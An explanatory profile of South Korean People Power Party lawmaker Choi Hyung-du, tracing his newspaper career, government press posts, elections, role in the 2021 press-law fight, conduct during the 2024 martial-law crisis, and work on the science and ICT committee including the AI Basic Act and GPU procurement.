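# Choi Hyung-du: from newspaper journalist to People Power Party lawmaker on science and ICT

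## Who is Choi Hyung-du, and what did he do before entering parliament?

Choi Hyung-du (최형두, also spelled Choi Hyung-doo or Choi Hyeong-du) is a former newspaper journalist who sits in South Korea's National Assembly for the People Power Party, the country's main conservative party. He has represented Masanhappo, a district of the southern city of Changwon, since 2020, and he won a second term on 10 April 2024, as Asia Economy's *People Power Party's Choi Hyung-doo Wins Reelection* reported. He is his party's negotiator on the committee that handles science, information technology and broadcasting, and he chairs one of its subcommittees. Before he stood for parliament, he spent twenty years at the Seoul daily Munhwa Ilbo, then nearly four years in press posts for a prime minister, a president and the Assembly.

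### The Assembly, its committees and the party's names

South Korea's parliament has a single chamber of 300 members, who serve four-year terms. Most represent districts, and the rest come from party lists. Voters elect the president separately, so the president's party may not hold a majority. Turnover is high. In *'Presidential Candidate' Defeated by 'President's Voice' Go Min-jung*, Hwang counted 151 newcomers among the 300 winners of the 2020 election, when Choi entered parliament.

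Most of the work on a bill happens in standing committees, each of which covers a group of ministries and agencies. Choi sits on the Science, ICT (information and communications technology), Broadcasting and Communications Committee, or the science and ICT committee for short. Its members also question the officials who run the ministries and agencies it covers, on a wide range of subjects. At one sitting on 8 September 2026, they asked about online platforms' handling of false information, a leak of personal data at the streaming service Tving, and whether AI was destroying jobs (서, 2026, *과방위, 플랫폼·티빙·AI 현안 점검…이진숙 '회피 결의안' 공방도*).

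The full committee passes a new bill to a bill review subcommittee, where a small group of members goes through the text with ministry officials and much of the redrafting takes place. The subcommittee's version returns to the full committee for a vote, then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its wording and its fit with other laws, and finally to the whole Assembly. The science and ICT committee has two bill review subcommittees, one for science, nuclear power and aerospace and the other for ICT, broadcasting and media. Separate subcommittees deal with budgets and petitions. On 19 August 2026, the committee elected Choi to chair the science subcommittee and Han Jun-ho, of the governing Democratic Party, to chair the ICT one (홍, 2026, *과방위 법안소위 구성…1소위원장 최형두·2소위원장 한준호*).

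Choi and Han are also their parties' secretaries on the committee (*간사*, which some translators render as "vice chair"). A party secretary negotiates with the chair and the other side's secretary over which bills come up, when the committee meets and which witnesses it calls. But a party with a majority can proceed without agreement. At the September sitting, Han asked the committee to add to the day's agenda a resolution urging Lee Jin-sook, a People Power Party member who used to head the broadcasting regulator, to stay out of debates and votes on matters concerning herself. The committee added it by 12 votes to 5. Choi protested that an Assembly ethics body had already found no conflict of interest, but Han read that finding much more narrowly. Choi's party then walked out and the remaining members passed the resolution, as 서 (2026) described in *과방위, '이진숙 본인 안건 회피' 결의안 의결…국민의힘 퇴장*.

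Control of the chair matters for the same reason. The Assembly elects committee chairs for two years, half of its term. By custom the parties negotiate how to divide the posts, but a majority can also fill them on its own. In June 2020 the Democratic Party announced that it would take all 18 after the conservatives gave up their share. Choi, a month into his first term, was already the conservatives' floor spokesperson, and Lee Ji-eun of Asia Economy reported on his meeting with the press that day. Talks stalled again in 2026, and on 30 June the Democratic Party put forward its own candidates for 11 chairs, including Song Ki-heon for science and ICT, according to *법사위 서영교·과방위 송기헌...민주당, 상임위원장 후보 11인 추천* (박, 2026). Song was presiding by September, so Choi now negotiates for the minority with a chair and a fellow secretary who both belong to the governing party.

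Choi's party changed its name four times between 2012 and 2020, so older news reports refer to it by different names. The Grand National Party became the Saenuri Party in February 2012, the month Choi left his newspaper. It became the Liberty Korea Party in February 2017, two months after the Assembly impeached President Park Geun-hye, whom Choi had served. In February 2020 it merged with smaller conservative groups to form the United Future Party, and Choi first won his seat as its candidate. It became the People Power Party in September 2020.

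### Twenty years at Munhwa Ilbo

Choi studied sociology at Seoul National University from 1981 to 1988. A biography published in 2025 gives his birth year as 1968, but he would then have been 12 or 13 when he started university. If he entered at the usual age, he was born in the early 1960s.

Choi joined Munhwa Ilbo in October 1991, just before its first issue on 1 November, and stayed until February 2012. The afternoon daily began with the backing of the Hyundai business group and took a conservative editorial line. He held three senior posts there.

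As chief political correspondent, Choi covered the parties, the National Assembly and the presidential office, institutions that later employed him. As an editorial writer, he was one of the staff who write a Korean daily's unsigned editorials, which give the paper's opinion, and columns under their own names. As Washington bureau chief, he reported from the capital of South Korea's main ally, where Korean correspondents spend much of their time on North Korea, the military alliance and trade.

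Choi also took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2001–2002, ten years into his time at the paper. His dates fit the school's one-year version of the degree for people in mid-career. Many of its students are officials or expect to become officials, but Choi returned to journalism for another decade, so the degree is weak evidence that he was already planning to leave the profession.

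### Three press posts in four years

Choi left Munhwa Ilbo in February 2012 and became head of public relations in the Prime Minister's Office the same year. South Korea's president appoints the prime minister, with the National Assembly's consent, to coordinate the ministries on the president's behalf, so the office has less power than a European reader might expect. The head of public relations briefs reporters on the prime minister's decisions, prepares statements and answers questions when a policy goes wrong. The prime minister at the time was Kim Hwang-sik, a former judge who held the office until February 2013, when President Lee Myung-bak's term ended.

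In 2013 Choi became presidential secretary for public relations planning under Lee's successor, Park Geun-hye, who was from the same party. The planning secretary works on what the presidential office announces, when and in what terms, and works to keep the ministries' messages consistent with it. The presidential spokesperson speaks on camera, and another official runs the press centre. The planning secretary ranks one level below the senior secretary in charge of all communications.

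He held it for about a year. By 11 April 2014 he had "recently joined the camp" of his former chief, Kim Hwang-sik, who was seeking the Saenuri nomination for mayor of Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae names new press secretary* (2014; Cheong Wa Dae is the presidential office). It is the first election campaign in Choi's career record. Kim lost the nomination in May to Chung Mong-joon, a member of the Assembly, who then lost the June election.

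Later in 2014 Choi became spokesperson of the National Assembly, and he stayed in the post until December 2015. The spokesperson represents the institution and above all its Speaker, who by law gives up party membership while in office, and has to explain the Speaker's rulings to reporters in terms all parties can accept. The job also moved Choi from the president's side to parliament's at a time when relations between the two were tense. In June 2015 Park vetoed an amendment that would have let the Assembly press ministries to revise their decrees, even though Speaker Chung Ui-hwa had softened its wording to win her approval.

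### A journalist in government

Choi's route from newsroom to government was common. His successor in Park's office, Kim Jin-gak, came directly from the daily Hankook Ilbo, where he was deputy managing editor and had earlier run the opinion pages. The Korea Times reported both moves as routine personnel news, without commenting on their propriety. In late 2015, Park chose Jeong Yeon-guk as her spokesperson, and he resigned as a department head at the broadcaster MBC to take the job. The post had been empty for 20 days because the previous spokesperson, Min Kyung-wook, had left to run for the Assembly, according to *Park names ex-reporter as new spokesperson*.

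Liberal presidents have also hired journalists, and the practice has drawn criticism. When President Moon Jae-in chose Kang Min-seok, a former political editor of the daily JoongAng Ilbo, as spokesperson in February 2020, Kang's background in journalism caused controversy. The presidential office said it had judged him on ability, according to Ryu and Son's *President Moon Appoints Kang Min-seok, Former JoongAng Ilbo Reporter*.

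That answer meets only part of the objection, since few people doubt that a political editor can do a spokesperson's job. The worry is that readers cannot tell whether a reporter who soon afterwards works for the government had been writing with that job in mind. People also worry about how the new official will deal with former colleagues. The first worry applies particularly to Choi, who had written editorials for a conservative paper and went to work for a conservative government within the same year. A longer gap would have made the question easier to dismiss, but the short one does not show that his journalism was slanted. A paper with a conservative line would probably have published conservative editorials whoever wrote them.

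For some of these journalists, the press post was also a step towards parliament. Min left the presidential office to run for a seat. Ko Min-jung, the subject of Hwang's article, was a television announcer and then Moon's spokesperson before she won a Seoul district in 2020, in the same election as Choi.

### From December 2015 to the 2020 election

The 2025 biography lists nothing for Choi between December 2015, when he left the Assembly's staff, and his election in April 2020. The timing of his departure would fit an attempt to win a nomination for the April 2016 general election, because would-be candidates could register from mid-December and public officials who wanted to stand had to resign by January. It would fit an ordinary change of job just as well.

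The next few years were difficult for a former aide to Park. The Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017, her party split, and the Democratic Party won the presidency that May. Choi returned to the news in April 2020 as a newly elected member of the National Assembly. Bu's *Who Are the Pro-Game Lawmakers Entering the 21st National Assembly?*, an article on the video game industry, pictured him with three other politicians, including the founder of the Assembly's game forum. Little in his two decades of political journalism or his later press posts had suggested an interest in technology.

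## How did he win his seat, and what did he do in his first term and in his party?

Masanhappo includes the old harbour and centre of Masan, a port city that merged with Changwon and Jinhae in 2010. Conservatives have held the area for decades. Choi's predecessor, Lee Ju-young, a former judge and fisheries minister, was in his fifth term and a deputy speaker of the Assembly when the United Future Party passed him over for the 2020 nomination. Choi won the primary to replace him, which was harder than winning the general election in such a safe district.

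In the election on 15 April 2020, Choi won 64,703 votes (62.96%) to 35,124 (34.18%) for Park Nam-hyun of the Democratic Party, according to Kang, in *[21st General Election] Gyeongnam United Party 12 Seats*. The United Future Party won 12 of the 16 seats in South Gyeongsang Province, including all five in Changwon, and only one of its candidates there had a larger share than Choi. The party held neighbouring Jinhae by only 1,405 votes. Kang lists Choi's age as 57, so he was born in 1962 or 1963.

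He won by an even wider margin in 2024. Asia Economy reported that night that, with 79.62% of the votes counted, he led Lee Ok-seon of the Democratic Party by 66.50% to 33.49%, or 27,199 votes. The final shares may differ a little, but Lee could no longer catch up because only about 21,000 votes remained to be counted.

Both victories came in elections that his party lost nationally. The Democratic Party and its allied list won 180 of the 300 seats in 2020, and the opposition parties together won 192 in 2024. Choi's party held the presidency under Yoon Suk Yeol from May 2022 to April 2025, but it has been in the minority in the Assembly throughout Choi's time there. A minority member can delay a bill, bargain over it or draw attention to it, but needs votes from other parties to pass one.

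Choi served on two policy committees in his first term. He was on the culture committee, which covers the press, publishing, video games, the arts and sport, when the Democratic Party brought forward its press bill in 2021. He also served on the committee for trade, industry, energy, small firms and startups. This committee oversees the ministries that set energy policy and distribute industrial support, so it is useful to a member from Changwon, a city of machinery, defence and power-plant manufacturers.

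### The fight over the Press Arbitration Act

The Press Arbitration Act lets people who believe a news report has harmed them seek a correction, a reply or compensation through a commission that mediates between them and the outlet. In the summer of 2021 the Democratic Party tried to amend the law so that a court could order an outlet to pay up to five times the actual loss if the outlet had published a false or manipulated report deliberately or through gross negligence. In some situations the court would have presumed that the outlet was at fault unless the outlet proved otherwise. The amendment would also have let people ask for online access to a disputed article to be blocked.

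The sponsors wanted to help people whom the existing remedies had failed. Korean courts tend to award modest sums in press cases, sometimes too little to justify the cost of suing. A small correction weeks later reaches few of the people who read the original story, which stays online. If a sensational falsehood earns an outlet more than it is likely to pay in court, ordinary compensation will not deter it, but damages set at a multiple of the loss might. The sponsors also excluded senior officials and the heads of large companies from claiming the multiplied damages, to try to stop powerful people from abusing the law.

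Critics doubted that this would be enough. A reporter investigating corruption often has good evidence for a story but cannot yet prove all of it, and an editor facing fivefold damages may drop the story. The presumption of fault adds to the pressure, because an outlet may have to reveal its sources to show that it took care. The exemption also would not stop an official's relatives or business partners from suing.

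Four civil society groups warned the Assembly in a letter dated 16 September 2021 that the amendment could seriously restrict freedom of expression and suppress critical reporting. They based their case on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which South Korea ratified in 1990. The article allows a state to restrict expression only through a law, for a legitimate purpose, and no further than that purpose requires. Protecting reputations is one such purpose, so the argument was mainly about whether the bill was too vague and its penalties too heavy.

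Opposition to the bill also came from the left. On 24 August the left-wing Justice Party and four media organisations held a press conference to demand the bill's withdrawal, according to Oh, in *Justice Party and 4 Media Organizations*. The four were the Korea Journalists Association, the National Union of Mediaworkers and the associations of broadcast journalists and of producers. The organisations had an obvious interest in avoiding larger damages, but they were unlikely allies of Choi's party.

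The Democratic Party had the votes to go ahead anyway. When a committee is deadlocked, Assembly rules allow a minority to send a bill to a six-member mediation panel, which can approve it with four votes. The largest party gets three seats and everyone else shares the other three. One of those three went to Kim Eui-kyeom of the Open Democratic Party, a small ally of the Democratic Party, and he supplied the fourth vote. Kim had been a reporter at the liberal daily Hankyoreh and then President Moon's spokesperson, a career much like Choi's on the other side of politics. The two former journalists took opposite positions on the bill, so Choi's years at Munhwa Ilbo cannot by themselves explain his position.

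The culture committee passed the amendment on 19 August. Five days later the parties clashed over it again in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, and the Democratic Party was determined to act alone if necessary, according to Oh and Geum's *The Legislation and Judiciary Committee Holds Full Meeting Today*. The committee approved it at about 4 a.m. on 25 August with the People Power Party absent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party to Unilaterally Pass Press Arbitration Act at 4 AM*. On 31 August the two floor leaders agreed to postpone the final vote by the whole Assembly until 27 September and to set up a negotiating body in the meantime, with two lawmakers from each party and four outside experts.

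On 7 September the People Power Party named Choi and Jeon Ju-hye, a former judge, as the two lawmakers among its four negotiators. The other two were outside experts: Moon Jae-wan, a law professor who had been a reporter at the Maeil Business Newspaper, and Shin Hee-seok, a legal analyst at a human rights organisation, as Lee (2021) reported in *People Power Party Appoints Moon Jae-wan and Shin Hee-seok as Private Members*. Choi and Moon had both worked for newspapers and could explain how a newsroom would react to the threat of large damages, but none of the four had a background in representing people harmed by the press.

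Choi's side wanted the multiplied damages and the blocking clause removed. It called the bill a gag on the press, and was more suspicious of it because a presidential election was due in March 2022. The Democratic Party was willing to soften the damages clause but not to give up its principle, and the talks ended without an agreed text. On 29 September the party backed down from its plan to pass the bill, as The Korea Times' *DP steps back on contentious media bill, agrees to form bipartisan committee* (2021) reported. The parties instead set up a special committee of 18 lawmakers, half from each side, to look at the whole media system, according to Na and Jeon, in *Democratic Party Halts Forced Passage of Media Arbitration Act*.

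It is hard to say how much of this was Choi's doing. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Withdraws Proposed Media Restrictions* (2021) credited the change to campaigning by coalitions of rights groups, though Human Rights Watch is itself a campaigning organisation and has reason to favour that explanation. The approaching election also made a fight with the whole press unattractive. The negotiating body's main contribution was probably delay, which gave those pressures another month to build while Choi and Jeon held out against a compromise.

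The bill lapsed when that Assembly ended in May 2024. Within weeks, ten Democratic Party lawmakers submitted a new version with damages of up to three times the harm. *A malicious push for punitive damages*, a Daum News editorial, attacked it as a repeat of the earlier attempt. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a wider law against false information that also allows punitive damages against news outlets. Choi's party tried to block it with a filibuster. The Democratic Party ended the debate after 24 hours and won the vote with 170 of the 177 members present, according to JURIST's *South Korea assembly passes controversial ‘fake news’ bill amid free press fears* (2025). So the 2021 negotiations postponed punitive damages for the press by about four years.

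### Martial law and impeachment

President Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, the country's first in more than four decades, accusing the opposition of anti-state activity. The constitution allows a majority of the Assembly to demand an end to martial law, and members hurried to the chamber while soldiers and police tried to keep them out. Early on 4 December, 190 of the 300 members, only 18 of them from Choi's party, met and voted unanimously to lift it.

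Choi was absent from the vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote* lists him among the missing members. The list wrongly places a member of the small Progressive Party among the conservatives, but Choi's later apology for having done nothing that night is consistent with his being on it.

Choi's reason is less clear, and his absence does not establish that he supported martial law. The party's floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, first called members to the Assembly and then moved the meeting to party headquarters, several hundred metres away, where about 50 of them stayed during the vote. Others were in their districts or could not get past the police, and some chose not to take part. Kim Ye-ji, a blind lawmaker from Choi's party, is on the list even though she went to the Assembly and tried but failed to get over the wall, according to The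 Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Kim Yeji Attempted to Climb Over Parliament Wall*. Prosecutors later charged Choo with obstructing the vote, and his trial was under way in April 2026, when The Financial News' *Kim Yong-tae, who testified as a witness* (2026) covered a colleague's testimony.

Three days later, on 7 December, he did follow a party decision. The opposition had 192 seats and needed 200 votes to pass its motion to impeach Yoon, so Choi's party could defeat the motion by leaving the chamber. All of the party's 108 members except Ahn Cheol-soo left. The Asia Business Daily reported from the chamber that Park Chan-dae, the Democratic Party's floor leader, read out their names one by one and asked them to return. Kim Ye-ji and Kim Sang-wook came back to vote, but Choi did not, and the motion failed.

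The party changed its tactics for the second motion on 14 December, and all 108 of its members attended, according to The Diplomat's *South Korean President Impeached by Legislature After Self Coup Attempt* (2024). This time the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, with three abstentions and eight invalid ballots. The Korea Times (2024) calculated that at least 12 ruling-party members voted in favour. The ballot was secret, so Choi's vote is unknown. If every opposition member backed the motion, 85 of his party's 108 members voted against it, so Choi more likely than not did too, though the totals are poor evidence about any one person.

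### In the party leadership

Choi was a spokesperson for his party's floor leadership in 2020, in his first months as a lawmaker, and by late 2024 he was its secretary on the science and ICT committee. Neither job gave him much say over the party's direction, but he gained more on 30 December 2024, when Kwon Young-se chose him for the emergency leadership committee. Korean parties set up such committees to run their affairs when their elected leadership collapses, and Han Dong-hoon had resigned as leader two days after the impeachment.

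The Asia Business Daily reported that Kwon's appointees were known for having weak factional ties. That was an advantage in a party split over whether to defend Yoon. Each appointee also had a link to a different group. Im I-ja had been a vice chair of a national trade union federation, Choi Bo-yoon had entered the Assembly as a representative of disabled people, and Kim Yong-tae was the party's youngest lawmaker. Choi Hyung-du came from the Busan and South Gyeongsang region and had worked in the media.

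The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and the party had to find a presidential candidate at short notice. Kim Moon-soo won its primary on 3 May. Early in the morning a week later, the leadership cancelled his nomination to run Han Duck-soo, a former prime minister who had not entered the primary. Party members rejected the switch in a vote the same day, and Kim stayed on the ballot. He lost to the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung on 3 June.

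Choi announced on 5 June that he would leave the committee. The next day he apologised in front of the Assembly's main building. He said that while Yoon was making a grave error, "I did nothing as a ruling party lawmaker", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Hyungdoo Issues Public Apology in Relay*. He said he had spent five years sheltering behind the leadership's decisions and using his junior status as an excuse. He also accepted blame for destroying "procedural justice" in the effort to unite behind one candidate, evidently referring to the attempt to replace Kim. He promised to stop hiding behind the party line and to work on changing how parties, elections and the presidency operate.

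There is some reason for scepticism about the apology, because it came six months after martial law, when the party had just lost the presidency, and carried much less political risk than a public break with Yoon would have in December. Still, Choi went further than he needed to if he only wanted to distance himself from a defeated president. He admitted fault in the candidate dispute, where he had been part of the leadership and could not claim he hadn't known what was happening.

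On 3 December 2025, the first anniversary of martial law, Choi and 24 other People Power Party lawmakers signed a joint apology. They called martial law unconstitutional and anti-democratic and promised to cut political ties with Yoon and everyone who had supported it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *25 People Power Party Lawmakers Issue Public Apology for Martial Law*. They also complained of the Democratic Party's "legislative overreach" before the crisis, but said that dispute should have been settled through politics, without the army. Fewer than a quarter of the party's lawmakers signed. By then Choi, who had missed the vote that ended martial law a year earlier, had taken a clearer position against Yoon than most of his colleagues.

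## What has he done on the science and ICT committee?

Choi has served on the science and ICT committee since 2024, the first year of his second term. The committee oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT, the nuclear safety regulator, the space agency, the state research institutes and the broadcasting regulator, so its work ranges from rocket engines to the boards of television networks. Each October, its members audit these bodies over several days.

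Choi became his party's secretary on the committee in 2024 and stayed on when the party went into opposition in June 2025. He was also secretary in September 2026, but almost certainly after a break. Committee posts lapse halfway through an Assembly's term, in this case at the end of May 2026. The Democratic Party installed Han Jun-ho as its secretary on 6 July at a meeting that Choi's party boycotted, so Choi probably regained the title some weeks later.

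Choi has chaired the science subcommittee since August 2026 and is also an ordinary member of the ICT subcommittee. His party is in the minority on both, with three of the eight seats on the first and four of the ten on the second, according to 홍's list of members. AI bills appear to go to the ICT subcommittee. The bill review subcommittee that approved the AI Basic Act in November 2024 also approved the repeal of a law on mobile phone subsidies, an ICT matter, the same afternoon. Choi therefore has one of ten votes on a new AI bill in subcommittee, and has more influence over bills on reactors, rockets and scientific research.

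### How the AI Basic Act passed

Lawmakers had been trying to write a general law on AI since July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The earlier bills lapsed with the old Assembly in May 2024, and members of the new one started again.

The committee held its first public hearing on AI law on 24 September 2024. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reported that Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute, asked for a minimal set of standards. Bae later became science minister, and Choi Hyung-du now questions him in that role. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted exceptions that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, copyrighted works and public records. In English reports of the hearing, "Choi" usually refers to the professor. The committee's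 chair at the time, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, also shares the surname.

On 13 November the two main parties' policy chiefs agreed to pass a law on AI. Eight days later the subcommittee merged 19 bills into one text, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The subcommittee left out a list of prohibited uses of AI after companies complained of excessive regulation, but kept extra duties for high-impact AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The full committee approved the text on 26 November with support from both parties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act*.

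The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to a clause exempting AI for defence and national security. He pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during martial law and asked whether the exemption could cover such tracking. Park Jun-tae, from Choi's party, objected to the ministry's new power to investigate companies because the original bills had not contained it. A culture ministry official wanted developers to disclose lists of their training data. The committee approved the bill anyway, and the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, promised that later laws could deal with defence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December.

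The Asia Business Daily's reports on these stages do not mention Choi Hyung-du. As secretary for the governing party, he would normally have negotiated the dates of the hearing and the votes with his Democratic counterpart, cooperation that a bipartisan bill needed. But the policy chiefs reached the political agreement, and nothing connects him to a particular clause.

He was also not a lead sponsor of any of the 19 bills. The law firm Shin & Kim listed the sponsors in a note to clients four days after the vote. Five bills came from members of his party, including Ahn Cheol-soo, and twelve came from the opposition. The other two had sponsors from both sides. Choi may have signed a colleague's bill, because a Korean bill needs at least ten signatures and the firm named only the lead sponsors.

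### Promotion or stronger duties

The Act provides for state support of research, training data, data centres and small firms, and requires a new national AI plan every three years. Companies must tell users when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must label AI-generated output. A company that provides high-impact AI must also manage its risks, be able to explain how it works, protect users and keep a person in charge of it. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the minister.

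The science ministry both promotes the industry and enforces these duties. Yang Seung-yeop, writing for the state-funded Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs in 2025, judged that the Act mixes European protection of rights with American promotion of industry and leans towards promotion.

Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University, argued for more regulation at the September 2024 hearing. He said the bills needed to spell out who had to comply, what they had to do and where a person harmed by AI could complain, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. He also cited the National Human Rights Commission's call for an independent supervisor. The final text partly met the first two demands, but it did not provide for an independent supervisor and left the detailed definition of high-impact AI to a later decree.

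Industry had the opposite worry. At another committee hearing, on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association asked for a grace period of two to three years for the regulatory clauses. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported that he also feared a competitor could trigger an inspection with a false complaint. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but in a partial concession to companies, the ministry will not impose fines for at least the first year.

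Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, sets out both sides' complaints. In a survey of 101 Korean AI startups in December 2025, 98% did not feel ready to comply, and the same rules apply to a tiny firm as to a conglomerate. Critics on the other side object that the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while the European Union's AI law allows fines of up to 35 million euros. The Act also does little for a person whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image with AI. It would penalise only the lack of a label, although a separate law punishes people who make such images. Lee recommends clearer definitions, higher fines and a timetable that brings in the duties one group at a time. The timetable would also answer much of the startups' complaint, since small firms mainly lack time and lawyers.

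Choi's position on the definition of high-impact AI, the size of the fines and the grace period is unclear, because coverage of the Act's passage and of the February 2025 hearing doesn't include his views on them. His later statements are mostly about whether the government is delivering the chips, power and factory projects it has promised, which puts him closer to those who want to promote the industry.

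Other members have examined AI's effects on people in more depth. At the sitting on 8 September 2026, Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party raised concerns about job losses, addiction and a wider gap between rich and poor. According to 서, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung replied that nobody had clearly established that AI was causing job losses, and that AI might also create jobs. Three days later, the Electronic Times reported that the broadcasting regulator was planning a separate law to protect users of AI services, with a right to refuse AI and a right to an explanation. Such a bill would probably go to the ICT subcommittee, where Choi would have to take a position on the duties themselves.

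### Counting the government's chips

Choi's most detailed work on AI concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. The government aims to secure 260,000 of them as part of its plan to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. During the October 2026 audit, Choi pointed out that about 81% of that total was companies' own purchasing plans. 한 (2026) reported in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* that the government also counted a chip as secured once it had signed a contract or placed an order, even if the chip had not arrived.

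The 81% figure could already be calculated from Nvidia's October 2025 announcement that it would supply about 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, with roughly 50,000 going to the government and the rest to Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. Choi's other figures are more damaging. Researchers and companies could use only about 13,100 government GPUs, or 5% of the 260,000. By early October the ministry had spent 80% of the year's budget for buying GPUs, but only 27% of the equipment had arrived. The large data centres meant to house many of the chips will not open until 2029 or 2030, according to *최형두 의원 "GPU 확보보다 활용 중요...예산·인프라 계획 점검"* (박, 2026).

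Buyers often pay for scarce equipment in advance, so a gap between payment and delivery doesn't prove mismanagement. But many of the chips that have arrived are going unused. According to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which drew on industry sources, only about 5,200 (51.8%) of the 10,104 GPUs that the government had allocated to 215 projects were in use in September. Buying more chips would not help projects that aren't using the ones they have.

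Choi therefore wants the ministry to publish separate figures for GPUs under contract, delivered and in operation, and to improve how it moves GPUs between projects. He also wants one plan that covers chips, data centres and electricity together. The separate figures would take little work to produce and would make it much harder for any government to present GPUs it has only ordered as if they were already running. The joint plan is more difficult, because a power line or a data centre takes years to build while a new generation of chips comes out about every year.

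On risk, Choi has focused on computer security. He criticised the government for leaving each ministry to respond to hacking on its own and for cutting by 27% the budget that helps companies adopt "zero trust" security, which keeps checking users and devices after they log in. He questioned whether the official security certificate for companies meant much, given the number of breaches. After banks found flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, he asked for checks on card companies, insurers and brokers too. He said Bae had promised that a plan covering all ministries would come soon. These are risks to the systems that AI and everything else run on, but his audit statement did not discuss the risks of AI models themselves, such as harmful errors or loss of human control.

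He said he would follow up on these points in the 2027 budget and in new bills, and he published his questions and evidence daily during the audit. 박's article reports Choi's own account of his work at the end of the audit, so it is better evidence of his priorities than of his results.

### Robots and reactors for Changwon

Several of Choi's proposals would benefit his own region. He wants the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a state research institute, to test its humanoid robots in factories in Changwon and the rest of South Gyeongsang Province. The argument is that robots need data on physical work, which is far scarcer than text, and that the province's shipyards and car-parts plants could supply it. Parts makers could then find a new market in robot components. Korean officials call this field "physical AI", meaning AI that operates machines.

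The idea has a sound industrial basis, although much the same argument applies to Ulsan, which has its own shipyard and car plants. It also fits existing policy. Since 2023 the province had been working on projects in physical AI for manufacturing and in the production of small modular reactors, which are nuclear reactors built largely in factories. In August 2025 it announced that the government had exempted both from the usual preliminary feasibility study and would start them the following year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongnam to Become a Hub for Physical AI and SMR Manufacturing*. In February 2026 Bae said the government would make the province a core hub for physical AI, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2026). So a Democratic Party government was already supporting the region's plans, which the province had begun before Choi joined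 the committee. He may have helped in Seoul, but the province and the ministries deserve most of the credit.

Choi has been more visible on reactors. In June 2026 the education and science ministries selected a reactor laboratory at Changwon National University to receive up to 100 billion won over ten years, and he promised to build a world-class research base around it (Yang, 2026, *Changwon National University selected for SMR research lab program*). In the October audit he asked the government to consider an American-style manufacturing licence for small reactors, under which regulators would check a reactor's safety during manufacture as well as at the site where it would run. A country that wants to build many identical reactors has good reason to adopt such a system. It would also benefit Changwon's power-plant manufacturers, and Choi chairs the subcommittee that would review the bill.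 Korean lawmakers commonly look after local industry in this way, but this local interest is a reason to want independent nuclear experts at the hearing.

He also asked the science ministry for a detailed plan to develop the next space rocket and make its key parts in South Korea. He pointed to the performance gap between foreign turbopumps, which force fuel into a rocket's engine, and those in the country's Nuri rocket.

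### The dispute over Lee Jin-sook

Broadcasting has taken up much of the committee's time in 2026, largely because of the dispute over Lee Jin-sook. The regulator she ran under Yoon was supposed to have five commissioners but had only two for much of that period. Lee and her deputy chose board members for the public broadcaster KBS and for the foundation that controls another network, MBC. Those appointments are still before the courts. Lee later entered the Assembly, and her party put her on the committee that oversees the regulator's successor.

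The Democratic Party demanded that she leave, and on 30 July she compared its members to pupils bullying a transfer student, the Herald Economy reported. In August Han objected to her seat on the ICT subcommittee. The September resolution asked her to stay out of many matters, including any disciplinary case against her, her decisions as regulator and a forum she had hosted on the 1980 Gwangju democracy uprising. When a Democratic member compared her to a skunk during the debate on the resolution, Choi called the remark a personal insult and told the other side to stop forcing a conflict of interest on her, according to 서.

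On 12 October the committee went beyond urging and barred her from the audit of the regulator. She had been asking its new head, Kim Jong-cheol, whether an earlier two-member commission had acted lawfully when it approved the privatisation of the news channel YTN. That decision came before her time, but she had a stake in the answer because her own decisions on KBS and MBC would be open to the same objection if a two-member commission could not lawfully decide on YTN. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 과방위, 이진숙 제척안 가결…與 "이해충돌" vs 野 "다수의 횡포"* reported that the vote was 12 to 0 because Choi and his colleagues refused to take part.

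That afternoon, Choi objected that the decision shut Lee out for three days, when the law only allows a committee to exclude a member from the specific matter in which that member has an interest. He also argued that the committee had no power to stop her without a vote of the whole Assembly, according to Kim Min-ji of iNews24.

The first objection is strong. Article 13 of the law on parliamentary audits limits an exclusion to the matter concerned, and the regulator also deals with spam, algorithms and many other matters unrelated to Lee's past decisions. NewsTomato reported that she would also miss the sessions with related bodies on 16 and 22 October. His second objection is weaker, because the same article lets a committee suspend a member, and the matter goes to the whole Assembly only if the member objects. Lee said she would object, so the dispute was partly about whether the suspension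 applied in the meantime.

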